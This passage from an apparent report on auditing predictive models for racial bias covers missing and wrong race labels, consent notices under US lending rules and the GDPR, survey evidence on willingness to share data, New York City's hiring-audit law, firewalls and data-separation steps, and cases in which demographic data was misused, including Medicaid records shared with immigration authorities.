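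Tomar proposes nine items for every audit report, which fall into three sets:

- **What the auditor compared:** the methods considered for reducing bias, the rule for choosing between them, and which of them produced identical predictions.
- **How to judge the comparison:** how much the result changes when someone reruns the audit with complete labels, how many labels were available and how many were unknown, and whether some groups lost more labels than others.
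- **Who bears the cost:** gaps for combinations such as race and sex, accuracy for the worst-served group, and which group that is and how often it changes between runs.

The second set comes partly from an experiment on US survey data. Tomar hid race and sex labels from several methods for reducing bias and checked whether the audit still recommended the same method. The recommendation changed in 37% of comparisons. But when the labels were complete and Tomar only reran the audit with different random settings, which also changed the sample, it changed in 54%. A changed recommendation is therefore weak evidence that missing labels caused the change.

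The experiment doesn't show that refusals are harmless, because Tomar always used the true labels to measure the results, and a hospital doesn't have those labels for patients who refuse to give them. Tomar's list also leaves out best-case and worst-case bounds, which auditors would do well to add.

### Wrong entries in health records

A race or ethnicity column with no blanks can still contain errors. Tan-McGrory and colleagues warn that without a formal policy, staff collect the data inconsistently, which threatens its validity. Older records may also come from forms that offered too few choices. Eicheldinger and Bonito (2008), in *More Accurate Racial and Ethnic Codes for Medicare Administrative Data*, compared the race codes held by Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, with people's own survey answers. The codes correctly identified only about 30% of Hispanic people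 and 55% of Asian and Pacific Islander people. Many codes came from Social Security applications, which until 1980 offered only White, Black and Other.

How much such errors distort an audit depends on their direction. In the worked example, suppose staff wrongly record 40 of group A's 900 sick patients as group B, and the model flags 36 of those 40. Group B then appears to have 140 sick patients, 96 of them flagged, and its measured sensitivity rises from 60% to 69%. Misrecording 4% of group A's sick patients has reduced the measured gap between the groups by almost a third.

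Suppose instead that staff recorded 20 of group B's patients as group A, and the model flagged 12 of them. Group B's measured sensitivity stays at 60%, and group A's falls only from 90% to 89%. The Medicare figures count errors of this less harmful kind, which leave people out of the smaller groups. These errors would still bias an audit if the people Medicare identified correctly were unrepresentative of their group, for instance because they had enrolled more recently.

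### Refusals that nobody made

Some recorded refusals are false. Mortgage lenders must ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex, and must record when an applicant declines to answer. In November 2023 the CFPB ordered Bank of America to pay a $12 million penalty over its mortgage data. According to the bureau, hundreds of the bank's loan officers reported for at least three months that every applicant had declined, when the officers had not been asking. The bureau also found that the bank had known since 2013 that many officers who took applications by phone were not collecting the data.

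Anyone who took those records at face value would have concluded that customers objected to the question. Bounds would still cover the missing answers, since the calculation doesn't depend on why they are missing, but the organisation would try to fix the wrong problem. Better wording can raise the response rate only among people whom staff ask. Separate codes for "declined" and "not asked" help if staff use them honestly. Managers can check by comparing refusal rates between staff members, which makes it easy to spot an officer whose applicants all decline for three months.

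## What people are told when they are asked

When a hospital or an employer asks about race, people may want to know what it will do with the answer before they give one. A complete notice covers six points:

- **Purpose:** what the organisation wants to measure, and whether it may also use the answers to change the model.
- **Choice:** whether people have to answer.
- **Effect:** that neither an answer nor a refusal will count in the decision about them.
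- **Access:** who can see individual answers, and whether that includes anyone who decides the case.
- **Retention:** how long the organisation will keep the answers.
- **Inference:** whether the organisation will estimate the race of people who decline, for example from their surnames.

### What the law requires

The table compares what organisations must tell people under three sets of rules. None of them requires all six points.

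| Point | US lender's self-test | US small-business loan | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To check compliance with ECOA | To help ensure fair treatment and meet communities' credit needs | The purpose and its legal basis |
| Choice | Answering is optional | Answering is optional | Whether people must answer, and what may happen if they don't |
| Effect | The lender may not discriminate because of an answer or a refusal | The same | No set statement |
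| Access | Nothing | A warning if staff who decide the application may see the answers | Outside recipients |
| Retention | Nothing | Nothing | The period, or how the organisation will set it |
| Inference | A warning if the lender will use appearance or surname | Nothing, because the lender must report a refusal as a refusal | The source of any data obtained elsewhere |

Under the CFPB's self-test rule, a lender can give this information orally or in writing, but must do so when it requests the data. The statement about discrimination describes the law rather than the lender's practice, so applicants who fear illegal treatment still don't know whether the loan officer will see their answer.

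The small-business rules give more detail on how to ask. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.107 Compilation of reportable data*, lenders must put the questions on a separate form or web page and display them prominently. On the phone, staff must offer the option to decline before they read out the racial categories. If an applicant picks a race and also ticks the box to decline, the lender must report a refusal, even if it knows the owner's race from another source.

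The CFPB's *Small Business Lending Rule Sample Form*, drafted for the 2023 rule, begins with the purpose of collecting the data and then warns that staff who decide the application may have access to the answers. *CFPB Scales Back the Small Business Credit Data Collection Rule*, a summary by the law firm Moore & Van Allen on Mondaq, reports that the 2026 rule replaced this form with a less detailed one and removed the express ban on discouraging applicants from answering. A lender still breaks the rule if its employees encourage applicants to skip the page. The summary also notes that the CFPB kept the firewall and the notice that goes with it. The CFPB's *Sample Data Collection Form* (2017), for mortgage lenders, was more persuasive, telling applicants that they did not have to answer "but are encouraged to do so".

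Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR set out the European duties. Besides the items in the table, an organisation must give its contact details and explain people's rights, including the right to complain to a data protection authority. It must do this concisely and in plain language. "Recipients" generally excludes the organisation's own staff, so an employer could comply without telling applicants whether the hiring manager will see their ethnicity, which is probably the most important fact for many of them.

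### A model notice

The left-hand column below is a notice for an employer that uses software to score job applications. The right-hand column explains each sentence.

| Notice | Reason for the wording |
|---|---|
| We use software to score job applications, and we want to check whether it works equally well for people of every race and ethnicity. | The employer promises a check, not a fair result. |
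| You do not have to answer this question. | A short sentence near the start reaches people who stop reading early. |
| We will not use your answer, or the fact that you did not answer, to decide on your application. | This describes what the employer will do, as well as what the law forbids. |
| Only our audit team can see individual answers; recruiters, managers and the scoring software cannot. | It names the people and the system that applicants are likely to worry about. |
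| If we find a problem, we may use the group results to change or replace the software, but we will not use your answer to train it. | "Not used for prediction" would leave training open. |
| We will delete your answer within two years. | A fixed limit is easier to check than "as long as necessary". |
| If you do not answer, we will not guess your race or ethnicity. | Without this, someone who declines could still end up in the data. |
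| We will publish the results for each group on our website every year. | Applicants can find out what the employer did with the answers. |

An employer should use these sentences only if they are true of its practice. In the EU, it would also have to add the GDPR details, which could go on a linked page. A US lender running a self-test would have to add the statements about ECOA. A two-year deletion limit would be a month too short for the lender, because it must generally keep self-test records for 25 months.

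### Which explanations reassure people

Most of the evidence on wording comes from health care. Baker, Cameron and colleagues (2005), in *Patients' Attitudes Toward Health Care Providers Collecting Information About Their Race*, interviewed 220 patients as they left a Northwestern University clinic that did not routinely ask about race. Although 80% agreed that health care providers should collect the information, 28% felt significant discomfort about giving their own to a clerk. More than half were at least somewhat concerned that someone could use it to discriminate against patients.

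The interviewers then read out four reasons for asking and measured how each one changed patients' comfort:

- **Monitoring quality:** the clinic would review the treatment of all patients to make sure that everyone received the best care.
- **Government recommendation:** several government agencies recommended collecting the data.
- **Needs assessment:** the data would help the clinic decide whom to hire, how to train staff and what health information to offer.
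- **Personal gain:** the data would help ensure that the individual patient got good care.

The explanation about monitoring quality worked best. Of the 112 patients who were not completely comfortable initially, 25% became somewhat more comfortable and 26% much more comfortable. Among non-white patients, the government and needs-assessment explanations lowered average comfort. Baker and colleagues suggest that the first implied that the clinic itself had no use for the data, and that the second raised fears that the clinic would train staff in racial stereotypes. They also suspect that the personal explanation sounded like a promise the clinic could not keep.

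Part of the improvement may be a statistical artefact, because people selected for low scores tend to score higher when asked again. But that would not explain why one reason did better than the others with the same patients. The bigger limitation is that the study measured patients' comfort, not whether they answered or told the truth.

*Potential harms associated with routine collection of patient sociodemographic information* (Petkovic, Duench and colleagues, 2018) reviews 18 studies, including a later telephone survey of 563 Californians that Baker and other researchers published in 2007. This time the needs-assessment explanation, which no longer mentioned hiring, raised comfort the most. Baker and colleagues thought the earlier version might have suggested hiring quotas.

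The quality explanation did worse in California, where it made about a third of people less comfortable. The researchers had added that few people would see the answers and that "the doctors and nurses caring for you will not be given this information". This may have alarmed people by making the information seem dangerous, or it may have bothered those who trust their doctor more than a clerk. Yet 42% of the same sample agreed that health care workers should not see the data. An organisation with a firewall should still tell people about it, because they need to know about it to decide whether to answer, but it shouldn't assume that this will reassure everyone.

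The small-business notice may also make some applicants less comfortable. In it, lenders must tell applicants that federal law requires them to ask the question, which resembles the government explanation that made non-white patients less comfortable. The finding might not apply here, because it concerns patients rather than business owners and a recommendation rather than a legal requirement, but the CFPB could test the wording before lenders start using it in 2028.

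People tend to object less to being asked about their race or ethnicity than to not being told why. In *UK ethnicity data collection for healthcare statistics*, South Asian focus group participants generally supported accurate records, but one Punjabi woman added that "we should be told why it is being collected". Interviewees in Toronto wanted to know how a hospital would use and protect the data and who would benefit, not just that the hospital needed it.

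Staff may also overestimate how many patients will object. Petkovic and colleagues also review interviews with executives from 28 Massachusetts hospitals. Executives from 17 of the hospitals mentioned concerns among staff, and executives from nine mentioned concerns among patients. But the review probably understates opposition, because people who dislike such questions may refuse to answer surveys about them.

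### Who holds the data

The hiring survey in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* asked directly about audits. The researchers recruited 833 job seekers in European countries covered by the GDPR and analysed the answers of 795. Participants first read an explanation of biased hiring software and had to pass a short quiz on it. They then made five choices, each time picking one of two ways to share their data or neither. The options differed in seven features, such as the payment, the type of data and who would store it. Afterwards, participants ranked the features directly.

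Their rankings did not match their choices. The table gives each feature's share of the total importance, in per cent.

| Feature | Direct ranking | Simulated choices |
|---|---|---|
| How the data are protected | 19.1 | 15.1 |
| What data people share | 17.6 | 10.8 |
| What kind of fairness the audit serves | 12.0 | 19.2 |
| Payment | 7.8 | 23.6 |

Participants ranked privacy protection first among the features and payment near the bottom. But payment mattered most when they chose between complete offers, followed by who stored the data (with a weight of 20.3%) and the audit's fairness goal. These weights depend on the options in the survey. Payment ranged from nothing to a $5 gift card, and a narrower range would probably have made it look less important.

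Participants also rated each option, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, so a score isn't the percentage of people who would agree. Research centres scored 77 as places to store the data, non-profit organisations 73 and specialised companies 57. Participants preferred audits by regulators or auditing agencies (74) to audits by the companies that develop the software (64). Splitting the encrypted data so that no single organisation held all of it raised the score for privacy protection from 76 to 86.

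Promising to do less with the data did not make people more willing to share it. Using the data only to evaluate hiring software scored 72, while using it to develop the software as well scored 79. The researchers suspect that people wanted their data to make a difference. This weakens the argument that limiting data to evaluation will persuade people to share it, but how the data would be used accounted for only 5% of the importance in the simulated choices. The finding also does not justify training a model on answers that people gave only for evaluation.

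Non-white participants were more accepting than white participants of several less protective arrangements. With only basic anonymisation and encryption, for example, the scores were 80 for non-white participants and 74 for white participants. This seems to conflict with the Northwestern study, in which Black patients were less comfortable than white patients. But the job seekers had just learned how an audit could expose discrimination, and none of them handed over data for one. They also belonged to a paid online survey panel, whose members may be unusually willing to share data.

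*Community Comfort With Automatic Sharing of Race, Ethnicity, and Language Data* (Brazer, Tessier-Sherman and colleagues, 2025) analyses an August 2022 survey of 1,196 adults in Connecticut. Of those surveyed, 84% were willing to give a hospital or clinic their race and ethnicity, and 79% said they would probably agree to have this information and their language shared automatically between the places where they received care.

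The gap between those totals is small, but Black and White respondents differed more clearly on the second question, about automatic sharing. After adjusting for other characteristics, Brazer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in willingness to tell a hospital. For automatic sharing, the odds that a Black respondent would agree were 0.46 times those for a White respondent. If 85% of White respondents agreed, for example, about 72% of otherwise similar Black respondents would agree.

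Trust mattered at least as much. People who rarely or never trusted their health care provider had 0.25 times the odds of agreeing to automatic sharing, compared with people who almost always did. People who rated their own health as fair or poor were also less willing than those in very good health, so an audit may miss some of the sick patients the model is supposed to find. The survey did not mention audits, and a clear explanation of them might have changed some answers. Still, an organisation that wants to share the data should tell people so, and not assume that consent to the original use covers sharing.

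### Where notices fall short

Many people will not read the notice. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed clauses in the terms of service such as one that demanded their first-born child as payment. More people will probably read a few sentences beside a question about race than a long policy, but few organisations will quiz applicants on those sentences as the hiring researchers did. The most important points should therefore be next to the question, with the rest behind a link.

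A false notice that people read and believe is a more serious problem. The explanation that most reassured the Northwestern patients was that the clinic would "make sure that everyone gets the highest quality of care". An audit can't ensure this, because the hospital may fail to fix a model even after the audit finds that the model misses more sick patients in one group.

Promising secrecy is risky too. In the California survey, 57% of people were at least somewhat worried that the government would use the data to find undocumented immigrants. A hospital can promise not to volunteer the data for that purpose, but it can't promise to defy a valid court order. HANYS's *Frequently asked questions* (2022), from a New York hospital association, gives a typical answer to patients who ask who will see their information: it is confidential, federal law protects it, and the hospital limits access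 to it. Patients can't tell from this answer whether their own doctor will see the information.

The assurance "your answer will not affect your application" can be false, because a lender may use self-test answers to find and compensate people it wrongly refused. The lender could instead tell applicants that it will not use their answers in the initial decision but may use them later to correct discrimination.

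Telling people may not be enough when they have little real choice. A patient who needs treatment can't easily go elsewhere, and may not believe that refusing to answer is safe. In a Canadian study that Petkovic and colleagues review, many participants said they would lie about their ethnicity if they thought the answer would affect their treatment. At Northwestern, 26% of Hispanic patients and 19% of Black patients said they would be less likely to go to a hospital that routinely asked for this information, compared with 7% of White patients. Distrust can therefore lead patients to lie or stay away, as well as to leave the question blank.

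The case for notice without consent is strongest when a hospital already has the data for a legitimate reason and uses them only to measure a model. Each patient's risk is small if the security is good, and letting people withdraw could bias the results against the groups that the audit is meant to protect. That reasoning doesn't apply to a lender that tells applicants they may decline and then records their race based on their surnames. The applicants were notified, but their refusal changed only how the lender got the data. The small-business rule is better on this point because it requires the lender to leave the answer blank.

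### Publishing the results: New York City's hiring law

Baker and colleagues argue that health care providers should share what they find with patients and communities. New York City requires something similar of employers. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use such a tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

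The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

For tools that produce a score, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The employer must publish the figures by sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, such as Black women, along with the number of applicants in each group. If the auditor leaves a group out of the ratios under the 2% rule, the auditor must explain why, and the employer must still publish that group's size and its selection or scoring rate.

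The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The ratios also don't measure accuracy. Two groups could have equal selection rates even if the tool rejected far more of the qualified candidates in one of them.

The summary gives only the total number of people whose race is unknown. Suppose a tool selects 1,200 of 4,000 white applicants (30%) and 240 of 1,000 Black applicants (24%), which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.80. Another 2,000 applicants did not state their race, and the tool selected 300 of them. If 500 of those 2,000 were Black, with 50 selected, and the rest were white, the true rates would be 26.4% for white applicants and 19.3% for Black applicants, and the ratio would be 0.73. The employer has to publish the 2,000 but not the 300, so readers can't calculate how much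 the missing answers could change the ratio. The city's guidance doesn't allow auditors to infer the missing data.

Compliance appears to have been poor. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Most of the other employers might not have been breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is hiding a bad result.

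The city's enforcement did little to resolve this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work well, because candidates who have received no notice may not know that software assessed them. US mortgage lenders must report to a federal body that publishes the figures, so a missing report is much easier to spot. New York could get some of the same benefit by requiring employers to file their audits in a public register. Employers that use screening software but consider it exempt could be required to file a short statement of their reasons.

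## Keeping the answers away from the decision

People have more reason to trust that their answers about race will not be used against them if the staff deciding their case cannot see those answers. US law requires such a barrier, called a firewall, for small-business loans covered by section 1071. The firewall restricts employees rather than software, so an organisation auditing a predictive model also needs technical barriers. Neither kind of barrier protects people much once a hacker, a new owner or a government agency obtains the data.

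### The small-business firewall

The CFPB's *§ 1002.108 Firewall* bars employees and officers involved in deciding a business's application from accessing its answers about whether women or minorities own it and about its main owners' ethnicity, race and sex. The ban also covers staff of the lender's affiliates. In May 2026 the CFPB dropped a question about LGBTQI+ ownership but kept the firewall. According to Moore & Van Allen, some commenters had wanted a simple notice instead, as in mortgage lending, because a firewall could slow decisions and raise costs. The CFPB refused because Congress had written the firewall into the statute.

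Under the official commentary published with the 2023 rule, an employee counts as involved only if they take part in a decision about a particular application or applicant.

| Employee | Does the firewall apply? |
|---|---|
| Underwriter who approves or refuses the loan | Yes |
| Loan officer who recommends an interest rate | Yes |
| Committee member who disagrees with the committee's decision | Yes |
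| Clerk who collects the answers and forwards the application | No |
| Employee who takes the committee's minutes | No |
| Engineer who programs the lender's systems | No |
| Employee who manages repayments after approval | No |

The firewall covers only the answers the lender collects for section 1071, so an underwriter may still decide the application even if they know the owner socially or learn that the business qualifies for a government programme for women-owned firms.

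A broad exception also lets a lender decide that an employee "should have access" if the employee's duties might require them to collect, see or use the answers. The lender must then tell applicants, by the time it asks the questions, that staff who decide their application may see their answers. It can make this choice for a whole job category, such as all its loan officers, without separately showing that a firewall would be impractical. It also does not have to hire staff, upgrade its systems or change its procedures to limit access. The exception covers only the jobs the lender has chosen, so giving loan officers access does not give access to underwriters or the chief executive.

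A lender can therefore exempt its loan officers from the firewall by adding the data form to their job description. This leniency made more sense under the 2023 rule, which also covered much smaller lenders, where one person may greet the customer, collect the form and decide on the loan. Most lenders still covered by the 2026 rule could probably collect the answers on a web page that loan officers cannot open.

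For predictive models, the larger gap in the firewall is that designing or programming a computer system does not count as being involved in a decision. An engineer can therefore open the full file of applicants' races while building the model that will score the next applicants. The firewall also does not cover the model itself, because a model is not an employee or officer, and it does not require a lender to restrict the staff of an unaffiliated software supplier. ECOA still forbids the lender to discriminate by race, so making race an input would expose the lender to a claim of intentional discrimination, but an applicant would have little chance of finding out that the model used race.

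### Building the barrier into the system

Suppose an employer asks job applicants their ethnicity to audit its hiring software. It could keep the answers from the software, and from the people who use and build it, in nine steps.

| Step | What it prevents | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the answers in a separate database | Recruiters and the software coming across them | Recruiters guessing from a name or an interview |
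| 2. Link them to the main records by a code | A thief who takes one file learning whose answers it contains | Identification by someone who has all the files |
| 3. Give access only to named audit staff | Casual browsing | Misuse by the audit staff |
| 4. Log each time someone opens the data | Hidden misuse, if someone reads the logs | Staff repeating what they have seen |
| 5. Approve a list of model inputs | New columns slipping into the model | Proxies on the approved list |
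| 6. Check that the training data do not contain the answers | Accidental copies under another name | Weaker traces of ethnicity in other columns |
| 7. Release only group totals | Managers seeing individual answers | Harm to the group as a whole |
| 8. Set a minimum group size | Exposure of people in very small groups | Readers comparing two reports |
| 9. Delete the answers on a fixed date | Misuse after that date | Use of copies that someone made earlier |

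For the second step, the employer generates a random code for each application. The ethnicity database contains only codes and answers. The hiring database contains application numbers, scores and outcomes, and a third file, the key, matches each application number to its code. When an audit is due, whoever holds the key adds the codes to the scores and outcomes, removes the application numbers and passes the table to the audit staff, who add the answers about ethnicity. The audit staff can then do their work without seeing names, and the key holder never sees the answers. This works only if different people control the key and the answers, but in many companies a single database administrator can open everything.

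The codes have to be random. If the employer made them by running each application number through a standard scrambling formula, anyone who knew the formula could run every possible number through it and match the results. For 200,000 applications, this would take an ordinary computer less than a second. Even with random codes, someone could identify applicants if the audit table contains too much detail. Only one applicant may have scored 71.38 on 4 March, and a recruiter who remembered the score could look up that person's ethnicity. Rounding the scores and leaving out the dates makes this harder but also makes the audit slightly less precise.

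An approved list of inputs is safer than a list of banned ones. A ban on "ethnicity" would miss a column called "grp_7", whereas an approved list excludes every column that nobody has reviewed. The check on the training data should also cover what the columns contain, not just their names. Audit staff can compare each column with the answers and investigate any that matches almost perfectly. They have to do this themselves because the engineers should not see the answers. Free text needs a separate check, since a doctor's note may mention a patient's race. Any score from an older model that used race as an input needs one too.

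The model can still use proxies for ethnicity, since postcode, surname and school may all be on the approved list. Audit staff can measure how well the approved inputs predict ethnicity by using a second model to guess it from them, as Ceccon and colleagues did. If the guesses are good, the employer should pay closer attention to the differences in error rates. Someone could also use the second model to guess the ethnicity of applicants who declined to answer, so the employer should restrict access to it as it does for the answers, and delete it when it deletes them.

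Group totals can also reveal information about individuals. Suppose the employer publishes running totals each month and sets a minimum group size of ten. The March report covers 12 Pacific Islander applicants and the April report covers 13. If only one person applied in between, the recruiter who handled that application now knows the person's ethnicity. Publishing once a year makes this much less likely. If a report hides one group's total but gives the overall total and every other group's, readers can work out the missing number by subtraction, so the employer has to hide a second group too. Even a group that meets the minimum size exposes its members' results if they are all the same. If the software rejected all 13 Pacific Islander applicants, anyone who knows that a colleague was among them also knows that the colleague was rejected.

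Deletion has to include backups and any copies that auditors saved on their own computers. The employer could instead destroy only the key and keep a short table of ethnicity, rounded score and outcome. That table is much harder to trace to anyone, but the employer can't use it to test a new model on the same applicants.

Cryptographic methods can offer more protection by producing the group totals without anyone assembling the full table. The nine steps are cheaper and protect well against curious staff and careless engineering, but they protect much less well against an organisation that wants to break its promise or is forced to.

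### How an evaluation-only promise fails

New uses of audit data often start with a reasonable request. A marketing team might want the data to see which groups the company fails to reach, or an engineer might want to train on it because the audit found a gap. Either use might do some good, but the people who answered did not agree to it. Twitter repurposed less sensitive data in this way. Between 2013 and 2019, it asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to keep their accounts secure, then let advertisers use them to target adverts. In 2022, it agreed to pay a $150 million penalty to settle a US government case.

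Hackers can steal the data. In 2023, they used passwords stolen from other websites to enter accounts at 23andMe, a consumer genetics company. They reached data on about 6.9 million people through a feature that matches relatives. Someone then advertised lists of customers with Ashkenazi Jewish and Chinese ancestry. The lists were dangerous because they combined names with ancestry. If ethnicities are stored under codes and names are kept separately, a thief who takes only the ethnicity records would have little to sell.

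The same company later filed for bankruptcy, in March 2025, with its customers' data among its main assets. More than two dozen states went to court to oppose a sale without customers' consent. A non-profit led by one of the founders bought the business that summer and promised to follow its existing privacy policy. Another buyer might have wanted to change it. An organisation that promises to use answers only for evaluation can strengthen that promise by writing it into a contract that binds any future owner, or by deleting the answers before a sale.

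A subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, can override the promise even when the organisation wants to keep it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, was investigating whether Jewish employees at the University of Pennsylvania faced a hostile workplace. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Trustees of the University of Pennsylvania*, the agency demanded the names of employees of Jewish faith or ancestry, and personal information about staff connected with Jewish studies, organisations and events. The university refused, and the agency sued in November 2025.

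On 31 March 2026 a judge ordered the university to hand over most of what the agency wanted. Bloomberg Government's *UPenn Told by Judge to Send Jewish Staff Names in EEOC Probe* (2026) reports that the order covered names and contact details, but not each person's connection with particular Jewish organisations. The judge then suspended the order while the university appealed, according to WHYY, a public broadcaster in Philadelphia. In July the agency dropped the demand and agreed not to seek the information by other means, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. This settlement meant that the university never had to comply, although the only court to rule on the demand had mostly upheld it.

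The EEOC wanted the names to protect the people on the list, but many of them may not have wanted that protection if it meant giving the agency their names. The agency could investigate an employer's hiring software in the same way, and an audit file would be an obvious thing to ask for. If an employer tells applicants that only its audit team can see their answers, it should therefore add "unless a court orders us to disclose them".

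Other agencies have less protective aims. In November 2026 a judge ordered New York City to hand over subpoenaed information about people living in a Bronx homeless shelter, according to Scripps News' *Judge orders Mamdani to comply with ICE records request in NYC* (2026). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which finds and deports people who are in the country unlawfully, had requested the information.

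### Medicaid records and immigration enforcement

ICE has obtained far more data without a subpoena. Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. States report Medicaid patients' details to a federal agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which keeps them in a national database. CMS had long told the public that it used personal information only to run its health programmes. Since at least 2013, ICE had followed a policy of not using such data for immigration enforcement.

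CMS began sharing the records with immigration authorities in June 2025, starting with those of millions of people in California, Illinois, Washington state and Washington, D.C. CMS officials tried to stop the transfer. Two advisers to the health secretary overruled them and gave them 54 minutes to comply, according to the journalist Joseph Cox, who also published the agreement CMS and ICE signed in July. The table shows the data involved at each stage. The first row comes from *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of allegations by the states that sued over the transfer.

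| | Whose records | Which data |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of June 2025, as the states allege | Medicaid patients in the places named above | Names, addresses, Medicaid numbers, immigration status and possibly health information |
| Agreement of July 2025 | Up to nearly 80 million patients, with no stated limit to non-citizens | Name, address, Medicaid number, Social Security number, date of birth, sex, phone number, locality, ethnicity and race |
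| Court order of December 2025, for 22 states | Only people who are not lawfully in the United States | Citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number |

Under the July agreement, ICE could also receive bank account details, email addresses and internet addresses. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that ICE officers could look at the records on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. but not download them. The download limit does little to protect patients, because an officer can still write down an address.

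On 12 August 2025 a federal judge in California blocked the sharing of data from the 20 states that had sued by then. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the judge found that the agencies had probably acted unlawfully because they did not properly consider the consequences of reversing a policy that states, doctors and patients relied on. The ruling did not rest on a right to privacy. In a footnote, the judge doubted whether CMS could have kept its old policy if the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, had objected, so the agency may never have had the power to give the assurance that patients relied on.

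The agencies then published new policies with their reasons, and on 29 December the judge let part of the sharing resume. In its second order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained why the main privacy laws did not prevent this. The Privacy Act and the rules under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, allow disclosure for law enforcement. An immigration statute requires federal agencies to give Homeland Security, on request, information on the identity and location of non-citizens. The judge still barred CMS from sharing anything else from the 22 states then in the case, because the agencies had not explained what else they wanted or why.

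That order was hard to carry out. KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026) points out that the version of the database available to researchers has no field that identifies people who are in the country unlawfully. The nearest category, patients eligible only for emergency care, also includes some lawful immigrants. In January 2026 CMS sent ICE far too much data. According to the State of California's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), the government later explained that it had sent data on people listed in the database as non-citizens, which would include many with green cards or visas. The government also said that ICE had kept this data out of its enforcement databases and would delete it.

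The data was also hard to delete. NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that one of the January files held data on millions of people and that another, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. The judge paused the sharing in late May. In July the government admitted that CMS had sent the larger file again by mistake. ICE deleted that copy, then searched more widely and found that half a dozen users still had the January original. An ICE official said the agency could not be sure it had found every version. ICE had also passed data to Palantir, which supplies it with an app that shows the addresses of people it may deport. Palantir told reporters that the data had since been purged.

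In the latest ruling, on 3 September 2026, the judge barred ICE from getting the data of people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. The states and the government have to negotiate over the data of other people with temporary permission to stay, such as those who came to the country as children and have protection from deportation. These orders are all preliminary, and none covers the states that did not sue, where agencies can share the data under their own policies. In a separate case, a New York judge refused to block the health department from sharing aid recipients' information with other agencies, including Homeland Security, because the non-profits that sued had not shown irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

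The July 2025 agreement therefore gave ICE access to data that included race and ethnicity, but since August 2025 the court has not allowed CMS to share those two items from the suing states. NHPR reported whose records the January files held, but not whether they included race.

An audit needs much the same combination of race and an identifiable record as these Medicaid records contained, though Medicaid did not collect them for an audit. ICE mainly wanted current addresses. A store that held only codes and ethnicities would have given it almost nothing, which is a good reason to separate ethnicity from identifying details from the start. Fear of such sharing may also affect who appears in an audit. In a 2025 KFF/New York Times survey, conducted before CMS announced the new policy, 51% of immigrant adults worried that health officials or providers might pass their information to immigration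 authorities, and 14% said that they or a relative had avoided medical care since January of that year because of immigration concerns.

### Harm to groups as well as individuals

The US government has also used statistics by race against a whole group without needing anyone's name. In early 1942, after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the US Census Bureau used its 1940 records to produce tables showing where people of Japanese ancestry lived, block by block in some cities. The army used the tables to plan the removal of about 120,000 people, most of them US citizens, from the West Coast to camps. In March 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of census answers for war purposes. The historians William Seltzer and Margo Anderson later found that in 1943 the Bureau gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The nine steps would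 have made the names harder to obtain, but they allow an organisation to release group totals like those in the tables.

Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that people who want to collect demographic data for fairness focus too much on individual privacy. They still take that risk seriously. Information about someone's race can lead to discrimination that the person cannot prove, and in the worst cases to detention or deportation. The organisation collecting the data may misclassify people or use their answers in ways they did not expect. Most methods of measuring fairness also have to link the answers to individuals at some stage, so some privacy risk is unavoidable.

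Their less familiar argument is that collecting the data can harm groups, including people who never answered the question. An organisation that starts to record race for an audit creates a new means of surveillance, with forms, databases and staff to maintain it. It may also treat race as a simple personal attribute. Andrus and Villeneuve object that being Black in the United States also means living with the effects of generations of oppression, which a column in a database leaves out. A reader who sees only that one group defaults on loans more often may conclude that something is wrong with the group.

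The organisation also decides what counts as unfair, because it chooses the categories and the measure. An employer could announce that its software selects the same share of each group when applicants object to the personality test the software uses to score them. Even if the employer's figure is correct, it might make their complaint harder to press.

Asking each person for consent does not fully deal with these harms. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, gave blood samples for what they understood to be diabetes research. Researchers at Arizona State University also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancient migrations, and the migration findings contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 and returning the samples. Anonymising the samples would not have solved the problem,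 because the findings were about the whole tribe, including members who had given no blood.

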